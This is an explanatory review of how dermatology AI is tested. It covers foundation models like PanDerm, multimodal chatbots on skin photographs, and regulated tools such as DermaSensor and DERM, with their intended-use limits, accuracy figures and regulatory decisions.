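In 2020, Liu, Jain and colleagues built a system to suggest which diseases could explain a patient's skin problem, rather than whether a growth is cancer. It learned from labeled cases, so it needed diagnosed examples of every disease it covered. Dolphin and Knowles trace the ranked diagnoses and confidence ratings in SCIN, the collection of volunteers' photographs, to that study.

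Labels like these take a lot of dermatologists' time. PanDerm, the general dermatology model from 2025, does most of its learning without them, in a first stage called pretraining. A program divides each image into small square patches and hides half of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a second network uses those to predict the numbers for the hidden patches. The target numbers come from CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions, which processes the whole image. To predict well, PanDerm has to learn which colors, textures and shapes occur together in skin.

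Researchers then add a classifier for each task and train it on labeled images. For most of their tests, PanDerm's developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, a method called linear probing. PanDerm is therefore more like a shared starting point for many separate classifiers than one model that recognizes everything.

The 2.1 million pretraining images described in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* still lean heavily towards growths. About 35% are crops from total-body photographs, 25% are microscope images of skin samples, 21% are ordinary clinical photographs and 18% are dermoscopic images. Two educational collections that cover eczema, psoriasis, infections and many other conditions supplied 149,377 photographs, about 7% of the total. Some of the other clinical photographs probably show rashes too.

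The 28 tests have a similar bias. Only five of the datasets cover skin disease in general, and two of those use the same 38,476 photographs with different labels. Nearly all the others concern moles, skin tumors or the risk of melanoma. PanDerm beat the next-best model on three of the general datasets, by 3.2% on the one with 9 categories, 7.1% on the one with 23 and 8.2% on the one with 74. The score used penalizes both missed and wrong diagnoses.

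PanDerm's developers also tested whether it helps clinicians diagnose a wide range of diseases. In the test, 37 clinicians viewed photographs from a pool of 200, covering 128 conditions, and gave up to three diagnoses before and after seeing PanDerm's top three. Their top-3 accuracy rose from 54% to 63.4%. When averaged over diseases instead of clinicians, the gain was 16.5 percentage points for generalists, such as family doctors, and 10.3 points for dermatologists and trainees.

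PanDerm did better alone than clinicians did with its help. Its first diagnosis scored 3.6 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.08 for clinicians who saw its suggestions and 2.83 for those who didn't. Clinicians evidently rejected many suggestions that were better than their own answers. But the developers fine-tuned PanDerm for this study, and the 200 photographs came from a public collection they also used as a benchmark, so this was probably not an external test.

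### Models that answer in free text

A multimodal model doesn't need a fixed list of diseases. An image encoder turns the photograph into numbers, which a language model processes along with a question to write an answer. Some of these models are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Others have extra training in medicine, such as Google's MedGemma, or in skin disease, such as SkinGPT-4.

Such a model could, in principle, answer that it doesn't know, whereas a closed-set classifier has to pick one of its fixed categories. Whether it does so depends on the question. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5,248 times for the three most likely diagnoses, and both models returned a ranked list every time.

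Free text is also harder to score. "Athlete's foot" and "tinea pedis" are the same disease, and somebody has to decide whether "fungal infection" should count as well.

### 5,811 hospital consultations

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five multimodal models on consultations from Yale's hospitals, in which hospital staff had asked a dermatologist about an inpatient. They collected 5,811 cases with 46,405 photographs. The reference standard was the dermatologist's final diagnosis or list of possible diagnoses.

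Each model named the three most likely diagnoses, and a case counted as correct if any of them matched any diagnosis on the reference list. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the matches in a sample of 2,000 cases from each collection. When dermatologists checked some of its decisions, it had rejected nearly a fifth of the answers they would have accepted, so the scores may be slightly low. Part of the difference arose because the dermatologists could also count diagnoses after the third.

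The table gives top-3 accuracy. DermNet and Fitzpatrick17k are public collections of clinical photographs:

| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Consultations, photographs only | Consultations, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 32.4% | 48.6% | 24.7% | 38.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.6% | 20.0% | 39.5% | 13.4% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 5.5% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 4.1% | 27.5% |
| InternVL | 7.7% | 4.2% | 20.3% | 8.3% | 21.5% |
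| SkinGPT-4 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Four of the five models did worse on the consultation photographs than on any public collection. The exception, InternVL, scored higher on them than on Fitzpatrick17k, although Jiang and colleagues write that no model improved. SkinGPT-4, the only model built for dermatology, came last in four of the five columns.

The consultations were harder cases, with about 44% involving a condition that needs urgent attention, compared with 19% to 20% in the public collections. That doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4.1 scored only 28.6% on the non-urgent consultations. Poor photo quality may also have contributed, although members of the dermatology team took some of the photographs, so the quality was probably better than in a typical referral.

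No dermatologist tried to diagnose the cases from the photographs alone, so there is no way to tell how much GPT-4.1's result of 24.7% reflects the model's weakness rather than photographs that don't show enough for a diagnosis.

### What the referring clinician's note changes

Every model did better with the note that came with the request, such as one describing an itchy, bumpy rash on both arms and both legs. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 27.5% with the note, so most of its correct answers must have depended on the text.

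Some notes also proposed a diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues call these "leading" and analyzed them separately. Their percentages translate into these results for GPT-4.1 per 1,000 consultations:

| | Note without a proposed diagnosis | Note with a proposed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from photographs alone | 235 | 231 |
| Correct answers lost after adding the note | 77 | 53 |
| Correct answers gained | 164 | 288 |
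| Correct with the note | 322 | 466 |

The notes helped far more often than they hurt. They sound more harmful in the paper's discussion, according to which adding context worsened performance in as many as 84% of cases for SkinGPT-4. The published figures are consistent only if that means 84% of the roughly 2% of cases that SkinGPT-4 had first answered correctly.

Jiang and colleagues warn that misleading notes could cause a model to repeat a referring doctor's mistake. This is plausible and would be dangerous, because a dermatologist might take the repeated diagnosis for an independent second opinion. But they did not separate notes that proposed a correct diagnosis from notes that proposed an incorrect one. GPT-4.1 lost a smaller share of its correct answers when the note proposed a diagnosis (23%) than when it didn't (33%), presumably because many of the proposed diagnoses were right.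 Measuring the danger would require giving the models notes with known errors.

Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether telling models a patient's skin type changed their diagnoses. For the 656 biopsied lesions in DDI, the Stanford collection of light and dark skin, they gave the models the recorded Fitzpatrick type, a wrong one or none. Giving the recorded type did not measurably improve accuracy. When the stated type was at the opposite end of the scale, ChatGPT more often left the correct cancer off its list. The wrong type removed five correct cancers from the list for every one it added. That result comes from an exploratory comparison of 97 cancers, and Gemini showed no clear change.

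### Urgent cases

A hospital might use a model to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first, even if the model can't name the exact disease. Jiang and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing each model's diagnoses with a list of conditions that need urgent attention, such as necrotizing fasciitis (a fast-spreading infection) and Stevens-Johnson syndrome (a severe reaction, often caused by a drug). They counted a case as flagged urgent if the model's diagnosis resembled anything on the list.

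| Model | Photographs only: sensitivity / specificity | With notes: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% / 73.2% | 59.1% / 59.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.6% / 61.1% | 60.6% / 51.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | 23.2% / 74.7% | 64.5% / 49.2% |

Jiang and colleagues consider triage a more realistic near-term use than diagnosis, but the triage results are poor. Out of 1,000 consultations like these, 440 would be urgent. With the notes, GPT-4.1 would flag 260 of the urgent consultations and miss 180. It would also flag 227 of the 560 non-urgent ones.

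The increase in sensitivity overstates the benefit of the notes, because specificity fell at the same time. For a program that flags cases at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. For GPT-4.1 they add up to 110% without the notes and 119% with them. The prompts in this study did not ask directly which patients were urgent, and the models might do better if asked.

### Where the mistakes arise

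Jiang and colleagues attribute most wrong diagnoses to the models' failure to pick out the important features of a picture rather than to faulty reasoning. Dermatologists rated some answers from 1 to 5 for specificity. On consultation photographs, MedGemma averaged 4.25 when its diagnosis was right and 1.23 when it was wrong. But the rating measured how well an answer described features of the correct disease, so an answer about the wrong disease would almost automatically score low, whatever had caused the mistake.

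*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma's image encoder separately with linear probing and found it comparable to PanDerm, and sometimes better. The complete model's diagnoses were not as good, which suggests that useful information reaches the encoder's output but is lost before the language model writes its answer. The comparison favors the encoder, though, because linear probing supplies labeled examples and a fixed set of classes, while the complete model got no labeled examples for the task.

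Training on local cases can recover some of the loss. In a separate Yale study, *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed open models a patient's photographs and asked whether a proposed diagnosis was reasonable. Their own model's balanced accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on 473 Yale cases raised this to 77.1% on 122 others. The test patients came from the same hospital, so the model might not improve as much at another hospital without training on cases from there.

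### Three models and a missing dermatologist

Dolphin and Knowles tested whether each of three low- to mid-priced general models agreed with dermatologists as often as dermatologists agree with each other. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers used a leave-one-out method on 78 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. They set one dermatologist's answers aside, combined the other two dermatologists' answers into a reference, and scored both the excluded dermatologist and the model against it. If the excluded dermatologist had listed two diagnoses, the model could also use only two. They repeated this for each dermatologist, which gave 234 comparisons.

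For example, suppose the two remaining dermatologists listed "eczema, psoriasis" and "eczema", and the missing one listed "ringworm, eczema". The missing dermatologist's first choice matches nothing, but the second is on both of the other lists. That dermatologist would pass the first and third measures below and fail the second and fourth. The models saw only the photographs:

| Measure of agreement | Missing dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
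|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on at least one of the two lists | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice is on at least one of the two lists | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice is the top combined diagnosis | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

Gemini matched the dermatologists on the two strictest measures and trailed them by 3 to 6 points on the other two. The third measure tends to make differences look smaller, because no answer can pass it if the two remaining dermatologists have no diagnosis in common. With only 78 cases, each percentage could also be off by about 10 points.

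Claude's scores are probably too low. It tended to give more specific names, and about a tenth of them counted as wrong because they did not fit any of SCIN's 370 categories. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered its score on the last measure by about 5 points, which would account for most of its gap with Gemini.

It also matters how the researchers picked the 78 cases from the 318 that all three dermatologists had considered clear enough to diagnose. The public data combines the three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list without showing who gave which. But each dermatologist's diagnoses appear in order of falling confidence, so a rise in confidence must mark the start of another person's answers. Confidence ratings of 4, 2, 5, 3, 4 would split into three lists (4, 2; 5, 3; and 4). The researchers kept a case only if splitting it this way produced exactly three lists of one to three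 diagnoses, with no repeats within a list.

This method can't work for an easy case in which all three dermatologists wrote one diagnosis with the top confidence rating of 5, because the rating never rises. The 78 cases were harder than the other 240, with more diagnoses per case and lower confidence among the dermatologists.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to which cases dermatologists found difficult. Their average confidence in their first choice was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, whether the dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. The correlation between the models' confidence and the dermatologists' was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that sent a case to a dermatologist only when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many of the difficult ones.

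Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details improved Claude's results on all four measures and worsened Gemini's on all four. But in Jiang and colleagues' study, hospital doctors' notes helped every model. Those notes may be more informative than a volunteer's answers to a form, but 78 cases are too few to establish why Gemini got worse.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study suggests that multimodal models are far from ready, while the other suggests that a model costing less than half a cent per case can match a dermatologist. The studies used different models, patients and scoring, so their results don't conflict.

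The two studies tested different models. The Yale study used GPT-4.1, which is older than Gemini 3 Flash, and four smaller open models. The patients also had very different problems. Those at Yale were in hospital, often with complicated drug reactions, while most SCIN volunteers had a rash or infection that had begun within the previous week.

The difference in scoring may matter most. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model named a diagnosis that a dermatologist had made, but they had no human score for comparison. Without one, GPT-4.1's 48.6% on SCIN looks mediocre. Dolphin and Knowles's best model scored 29.1% on their strictest measure, which looks impressive only because the dermatologists scored 28.6%. If Jiang and colleagues had asked dermatologists to diagnose the Yale photographs without examining the patients, those dermatologists might also have scored low.

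### Tests of newer models

There appear to be no published tests yet of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on skin pictures. They may do considerably better than the models described here, but tests of models from the past year or so show no steady improvement.

*SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a top-3 accuracy of 31.5% for GPT-5.2 on 1,000 images from Fitzpatrick17k. In the Yale study, the older GPT-4.1 scored 32.4% on a different sample of the same collection. The two teams scored near misses differently, which could hide a small improvement between the models but probably not a large one. GPT-5.2 scored 56.9% on about 200 images from the SkinFlow developers' own collection.

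Results also vary by disease. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, ChatGPT-5 was the best of four models at telling psoriasis from similar conditions, but all three dermatologists got every case right. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, 17 dermatologists were right about nail disorders 70.6% of the time, while four chatbots were right 25.0% of the time. Each chatbot's margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance.

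*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, on blistering diseases of the mouth and found it significantly more accurate than Gemini Pro 3. Both models had clinical information as well as photographs, and the test covered only four classes, a much narrower problem than diagnosing an unexplained rash.

### Do broad models get worse at cancer?

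A model that covers more diseases can mistake a cancer for more things. The Aysa app, which did well on acne and vitiligo, named only 10% of malignant tumors correctly. None of these studies tests whether covering more diseases in itself makes a model worse at identifying cancers, which would require training one model on lesions alone and another on lesions and rashes, then testing both on the same cancers.

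Broad pretraining at least doesn't seem to hurt. PanDerm was significantly better than three other pretrained models on 9 of 10 lesion datasets. When 41 clinicians sorted dermoscopic images into seven lesion types, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm's help, and PanDerm alone scored 81%. But each of these tests used a classifier that covered only the lesion types in question, so PanDerm could not have mistaken a cancer for eczema.

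PanDerm did less well against experts on a more realistic mix of lesions. In June 2026, Anriot and colleagues compared three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 common, rare and atypical cases. Dermatology Times reports that dermatologists with more than ten years' experience were the most accurate, at 74.2%. ReachMD identifies the systems as an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm. The image-only version performed about as well as physicians with three to ten years' experience, according to HMP Global (2026), and the multimodal version did worse.

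General chatbots seem to flag too many benign lesions as possible cancers. In Bhagwat and colleagues' test on DDI, ChatGPT 5.2 had a specificity of 42.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.9%, so ChatGPT flagged about 279 of the 485 benign lesions and Gemini about 374. A lesion counted as flagged if any of the three diagnoses was a cancer. That rule is strict for this dataset, because every lesion had worried a doctor enough to biopsy it, and a careful dermatologist would often list a cancer as one of three possibilities. On the same photographs, ModelDerm cleared most of the benign lesions but missed most of the cancers.

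Chatbots don't all err in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* describes a test on 807 images of melanomas and moles in which ChatGPT-4o had high sensitivity and lower specificity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had the reverse. A clinic can adjust the threshold of a conventional classifier, but a chatbot that returns three diagnoses has no threshold to adjust, so the clinic would have to change the question and test the model again.

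### Could the models have seen the test pictures?

Many test images are on public websites, often with the diagnosis beside them. A model trained on those pages may have been trained on both the photograph and the answer. PanDerm's developers point out that a more specialized model, SwAVDerm, was trained on skin pictures collected from the web, including images from ISIC and DermNet, two of the usual sources of test sets.

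PanDerm's developers pretrained it mainly on private collections to reduce the risk of testing it on images used in pretraining. For the 2024 ISIC images, they excluded three institutions from pretraining and tested on those. Other tests were less independent, because two Australian studies of moles supplied images for both pretraining and testing. Pretraining used no diagnoses, so PanDerm couldn't have memorized them, but it would have been trained on images from the same cameras and possibly the same patients.

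Outsiders can't check general models this way, because their makers don't publish complete lists of training images. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* states that the three models had not trained on its test images, but only the companies could confirm that.

The results so far don't suggest that the models memorized public test images wholesale. GPT-5.2 scored much lower on the public Fitzpatrick17k images than on the SkinFlow developers' own collection. GPT-4.1 did worse on the Yale photographs than on public ones, as memorization would predict, but the Yale cases were also harder. SCIN has been public since 2024, so Gemini 3 Flash may have trained on some of the cases where it matched the dermatologists.

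The SkinFlow developers' own model had a top-3 accuracy 24 points above GPT-5.2's on the public Fitzpatrick17k collection but only 3 points above it on the in-house images. Its training pictures may have resembled the public collection more closely than the in-house one. A fairer test would use new photographs that have never been online and have dermatologists diagnose them too.

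## What were approved and marketed tools tested on?

Companies have tested most approved skin AI on lesions that a doctor already suspected were cancer. Those tests match the products' intended use, meaning the patients, users and purpose that regulators permit, but they give little idea of how the products perform on rashes.

### DermaSensor and the lesions family doctors chose

In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who aren't dermatologists. It shines white light into a lesion rather than photographing it, measures the light that scatters back, and uses a machine-learning algorithm to classify the pattern. The result is either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and an "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10.

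The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, limits the device to patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that the doctor already suspects is melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The result is meant to help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The summary rules out using the device for screening.

The main trial stayed close to that intended use. Thirty primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia chose 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 patients, scanned each one without seeing the result, and biopsied all of them. Pathologists classed 224 as high-risk, which meant one of the three cancers or a severely atypical mole:

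| | "Investigate Further" | "Monitor" |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk lesions | 214 | 10 |
| Other lesions | 1,074 | 281 |

The device's sensitivity was therefore 95.5% and its specificity 20.7%. The doctors' own judgments of the same lesions had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. Much of that difference arises because the device flagged lesions more readily than the doctors did. The FDA estimates that if the doctors had flagged enough lesions to match the device's sensitivity, their specificity would have been only 9.0%. The device did less well on melanoma alone, catching 24 of 29.

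"Monitor" results were also unreliable in a separate study of 64 lesions, where a second scan gave the same result only 46% of the time.

The FDA also wanted to know whether doctors made better decisions with the device. In one study, 108 primary care doctors assessed photographs of 25 malignant and 25 benign lesions, with and without the device's answer. Seeing the answer raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4% but lowered their specificity from 44.2% to 32.4%, so they would have referred more people with cancer and also more people without cancer.

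The main trial left out lesions on skin affected by psoriasis, eczema or a similar condition. It also left out lesions wider than 15 millimeters, lesions within a centimeter of the eye, and lesions on palms, soles, scars, lips and genitals. Of the 1,005 participants, 97% were White, and 128 had Fitzpatrick skin types V or VI.

The decision summary's table of benign conditions that can be mistaken for cancer lists dermatitis as a mimic of squamous cell carcinoma, and acne and rosacea as mimics of basal cell carcinoma. The data used to train and tune the algorithm included no cases of any of these. In the main trial, biopsies found a few inflammatory conditions, three cases of folliculitis and one of rosacea. Another 53 lesions are listed only as "other". That is far too little evidence to predict how DermaSensor would respond to a rash, and neither of its two possible results would identify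 the rash.

Dermatologists have also tested the device, in a company-funded study of 333 lesions at four US dermatology offices. The Hospitalist reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 26.2%. The permitted use is already wider in Europe, where qualified healthcare professionals may use the device in dermatology clinics as well as primary care, according to HospiMedica's *Handheld AI Device for Point-of-Care Skin Lesion Assessment Receives CE Mark*. A CE mark shows that a product meets the European Union's requirements for sale.

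### DERM and the urgent cancer pathway

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, helps sort patients after general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) have referred them to an urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a phone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. If it labels the lesion cancerous or precancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case.

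The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, assessed this use in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. In March 2026, NICE revised the evidence plan but did not change its recommendations.

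GPs choose the lesions, but DERM can't assess all of them. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, for example because hair covers them or because they are on a palm, a sole, a nail or a mucous membrane. NICE cites two studies by Marsden and colleagues that compared DERM with dermatologists. The table gives sensitivity first and specificity second:

| Comparison | DERM | Dermatologists |
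|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists working remotely from images (2024) | 94.0% / 73.3% | 97.0% / 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person (2023) | 96.0% / 45.0% | 93.8% / 77.4% |

Neither study was designed to prove that DERM's sensitivity was equivalent to the dermatologists', but the confidence intervals overlapped in both. The specificities differed more. Out of 100 lesions that weren't cancer, DERM would have cleared 45 and dermatologists who saw the patients would have cleared 77.

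DERM has more results from everyday use than most skin AI. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals, with confirmed outcomes for 8,571 lesions. DERM's specificity for cancer there was 70.1% to 73.4%, according to NICE. But the clinicians reviewing its work overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges it proposed. Given DERM's high sensitivity, few of those patients can have had cancer, so the reviewers may have been very cautious or had some other reason to see them.

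The company changed DERM's algorithm partway through that study, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary of the same title. In their reply, *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) acknowledge growing evidence that AI devices can perform worse in real use than in trials.

In its first three months at a dermatology department in the North West of England, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists (*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). It also raised more false alarms. Of the lesions it flagged, 46.5% were true positives, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists.

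The largest set of results comes from the manufacturer's own staff. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues) covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 had a confirmed diagnosis, and its sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% across the different cancers and precancers.

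DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that a dermatologist had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a doctor had biopsied and a pathologist had found to be benign. As in earlier tests of DERM, the biopsied lesions were harder to classify. The 87.1% measures agreement with dermatologists more than accuracy, because their opinion was the reference standard for that group.

DERM has had little testing on dark skin. In the two studies by Marsden and colleagues, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's NHS data showed no missed cancers in people with Fitzpatrick types V and VI, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. NICE requires a health professional to review every DERM result for people with black or brown skin.

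### Psoriasis on the cancer pathway

British dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Some of the rest are people with inflammatory skin disease.

A GP might mistake a single scaly patch of psoriasis for an early carcinoma and refer the patient urgently. A dermatologist could diagnose the psoriasis and start treatment at the same appointment. If DERM assesses the patch first and classifies it as benign, a study of its accuracy would count the case as a success, but the patient would leave the urgent pathway and may have to join the routine queue for a diagnosis. NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments in 2024, and only 63% took place within the 18-week target.

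Clinical experts raised this problem with NICE. They also doubted that DERM would free up much of dermatologists' time if many patients moved from the urgent queue to the routine one. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* instead describes DERM as a way to free up capacity and reduce waiting times. Both could be partly right. If DERM removes enough harmless moles from the urgent pathway, dermatologists will have more time for psoriasis, but a patient whose psoriasis DERM has classed as non-cancerous could still wait longer than before. NICE has asked for evidence of DERM's effect on both queues.

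### From a hospital photographer to a pharmacy customer

In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, a version that works on ordinary phone photographs. Skin Analytics (2026) describes it as the only smartphone-compatible skin cancer tool with a CE mark in Class III, the EU's highest-risk category of medical device. The company wants healthcare providers to offer it in primary care, pharmacies and community settings.

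DERM Zero's user takes a photograph showing where the lesion is and a close-up of "a mole", according to HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026). The tool then recommends either a referral or no further action, and no clinician has to check the answer. "No further action" would be the wrong recommendation for someone with ringworm, which isn't cancer but does need treatment.

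We can't assume that DERM's NHS results apply to this version, because in the NHS a GP has already judged the lesion suspicious and trained staff have taken a dermoscopic image of it. NICE says DERM's accuracy relies on high-quality photographs taken by trained staff. The launch announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for plain phone photographs. It says DERM performs at least as well as a face-to-face dermatologist, but in the 2023 comparison by Marsden and colleagues, this was true of its sensitivity and not its specificity.

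Dermalyser, another European product, received its CE mark in May 2025 and still uses a dermoscopic image to give a risk score for melanoma (Dermatology Times, 2025).

The FDA has been more restrictive about apps for the public. As of March 2026, it had not authorized any phone or web app that lets people without medical training assess their own skin lesions.

Studies of apps sold to the public may test them on patients instead. *Validation of a market approved artificial intelligence mobile* reports a study of a CE-marked app for detecting skin cancers and precancers, tested on 785 lesions. The participants were patients who already had at least one suspicious lesion, and the app assessed their skin only after a clinician had made a diagnosis. That design can show how well the app classifies lesions, but not what happens when people choose for themselves what to photograph.

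Only about half of the requests to ModelDerm's free website seemed to show a growth, which gives some idea of what users would choose to submit.

### Is it fair to ask about rashes?

The companies can defend this narrow testing well, because if a regulator authorizes a device for one use, the maker should test it for that use, and a doctor who tries it on eczema is misusing it. *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study, recommends that developers be specific about intended use because diagnostic tools can mislead when people use them on patients unlike those in the tests.

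NICE left Moleanalyzer Pro out of its assessment of DERM because the maker of Moleanalyzer Pro intends it to help with biopsy decisions about pigmented lesions, not to sort referrals.

Adding rashes to a test could make a device look better than it is. If DermaSensor's trial had included 1,000 obvious rashes and the device had returned "Monitor" for all of them, its specificity would have risen from 20.7% to 54.4%, but a doctor who used it only on suspicious lesions would get as many false alarms as before.

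In March 2026 the FDA built this reasoning into its rules for a group of devices that help doctors trained in skin cancer. It moved two older products, MelaFind and Nevisense, into a lower-risk class, so that makers of similar devices can apply through a shorter process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), requires makers to test on lesions that typical users, such as dermatologists, have selected. Makers must justify their choice of benign lookalikes, normally show at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, and show that doctors classify lesions more accurately with the device than without it.

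Most members of the FDA's advisory panel had wanted more information before the change. The FDA replied that it had enough, partly because a doctor would already have found a suspicious lesion and would use the device only as an aid. Intended use therefore affects the choice of test cases and is also part of the FDA's reason for accepting the evidence it has.

The weak point in the defense is that someone must first decide whether a spot is suitable. In the same order, the FDA writes that choosing suitable lesions requires a trained clinician, and it refused requests to open this group of devices to general practitioners. DermaSensor belongs to a separate group that the FDA created for doctors without that training.

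DermaSensor's maker did let such doctors choose the lesions in its main trial, which is a strength, but they chose lesions they were going to biopsy. In a busy practice, a doctor might also use the device on a spot that is merely puzzling. Data from the device's development suggest that this difference matters, because specificity was 20.6% on lesions that doctors biopsied and 33.0% on lesions that they selected but did not biopsy. Neither result is much evidence of how the device performs on rashes.

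The rashes that matter most here are those that look like cancer to the device's user. GPs sometimes make this mistake, as the psoriasis and other inflammatory conditions on the NHS's urgent pathway show, and patients would presumably make it more often. A company can fairly leave obvious acne on a teenager's face out of its tests, but it has less justification for leaving out a lone patch of eczema that a GP might take for a carcinoma, because such patches will sometimes reach the device even when everyone follows the instructions.

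There has also been too little testing in the right setting. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, an earlier review, found that most studies took place in hospitals and that none reported outcomes that matter to patients.

### Do people keep to the label?

In its March 2026 order, the FDA warns that users might misuse a device by trying it on the wrong patients, body sites or kinds of lesion, or by relying on its answer alone. Some doctors and professional groups had told the agency that untrained users would cause false alarms and missed cancers. The FDA's remedies are mostly instructions, user training, warnings on the label and tests of whether people can follow them.

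In DermaSensor's test of that kind, 15 primary care doctors and 15 nurses, nurse practitioners and physician assistants tried the device on mock lesions, and all 30 could say when to use it and when not to. That shows they understood the label, but users could still ignore it when a worried patient asks for a quick check. The decision summary and the order include no data on how often that happens.

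There are signs that NHS staff keep to DERM's limits. McLauchlan and colleagues included 150,854 patients but only 116,419 assessed lesions, so at least 34,435 patients (23%) had no lesion that DERM assessed. That is close to the share of lesions that NICE describes as ineligible, which suggests that staff do hold back lesions on nails and palms. These figures don't show whether they also hold back rashes.

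### Burns and acne

The FDA has authorized at least one image-based AI for a skin problem other than cancer. In May 2026 it approved DeepView, which marks the parts of a burn that are unlikely to heal within 21 days with conservative treatment alone. The FDA's order requires tests on wounds that typical users have selected, covering a justified range of wound types, but it doesn't include results (FDA, 2026). DeepView largely avoids the problem of choosing the right kind of spot, because patients and doctors usually know when a wound is a burn.

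Acne is harder because rosacea and folliculitis can look like it. Suppose a state let an AI prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, provided a physician approved every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviewed the decisions afterward for the next 400.

These checks would limit the harm from early mistakes, but 100 patients are too few to show that serious mistakes are rare. If physicians found none in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they found none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

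The checks would reveal even less about people who only think they have acne. If five of the first 100 patients had rosacea and the AI recognized all five, it could still miss up to 45% of rosacea cases. Limiting the AI to creams would probably protect those patients better than the early reviews, because a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong pill.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes its program for piloting new AI tools as a 12-month test that temporarily removes regulatory barriers so the state can collect data, and it says that taking part is not an endorsement. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about one pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

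### What developers should disclose

Doctors can keep to a tool's limits only if its maker states them. Ingvar, Oloruntoba and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum labelling requirements for dermatology artificial intelligence-based Software as Medical Device (SaMD)*, found no clear minimum requirements for labelling dermatology AI and drew up recommendations. The FDA's March 2026 order now requires the labels of the devices it covers to describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, give results for relevant subgroups and name any groups for whom the device has not been validated.

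Researchers have a guideline of their own, called CLEAR Derm. Nineteen members of ISIC's AI working group wrote it, and Daneshjou, Barata and colleagues, in *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology*, set it out as a checklist for developers and reviewers. According to The Hospitalist, it asks developers to explain:

- how many images they used and how they divided them between training and testing
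- which images they included and excluded, and why
- whether any test images came from an outside source
- how their images might differ from those the tool will meet in real use

It also asks them to base labels on biopsies where they can, while recognizing that even those labels contain errors.

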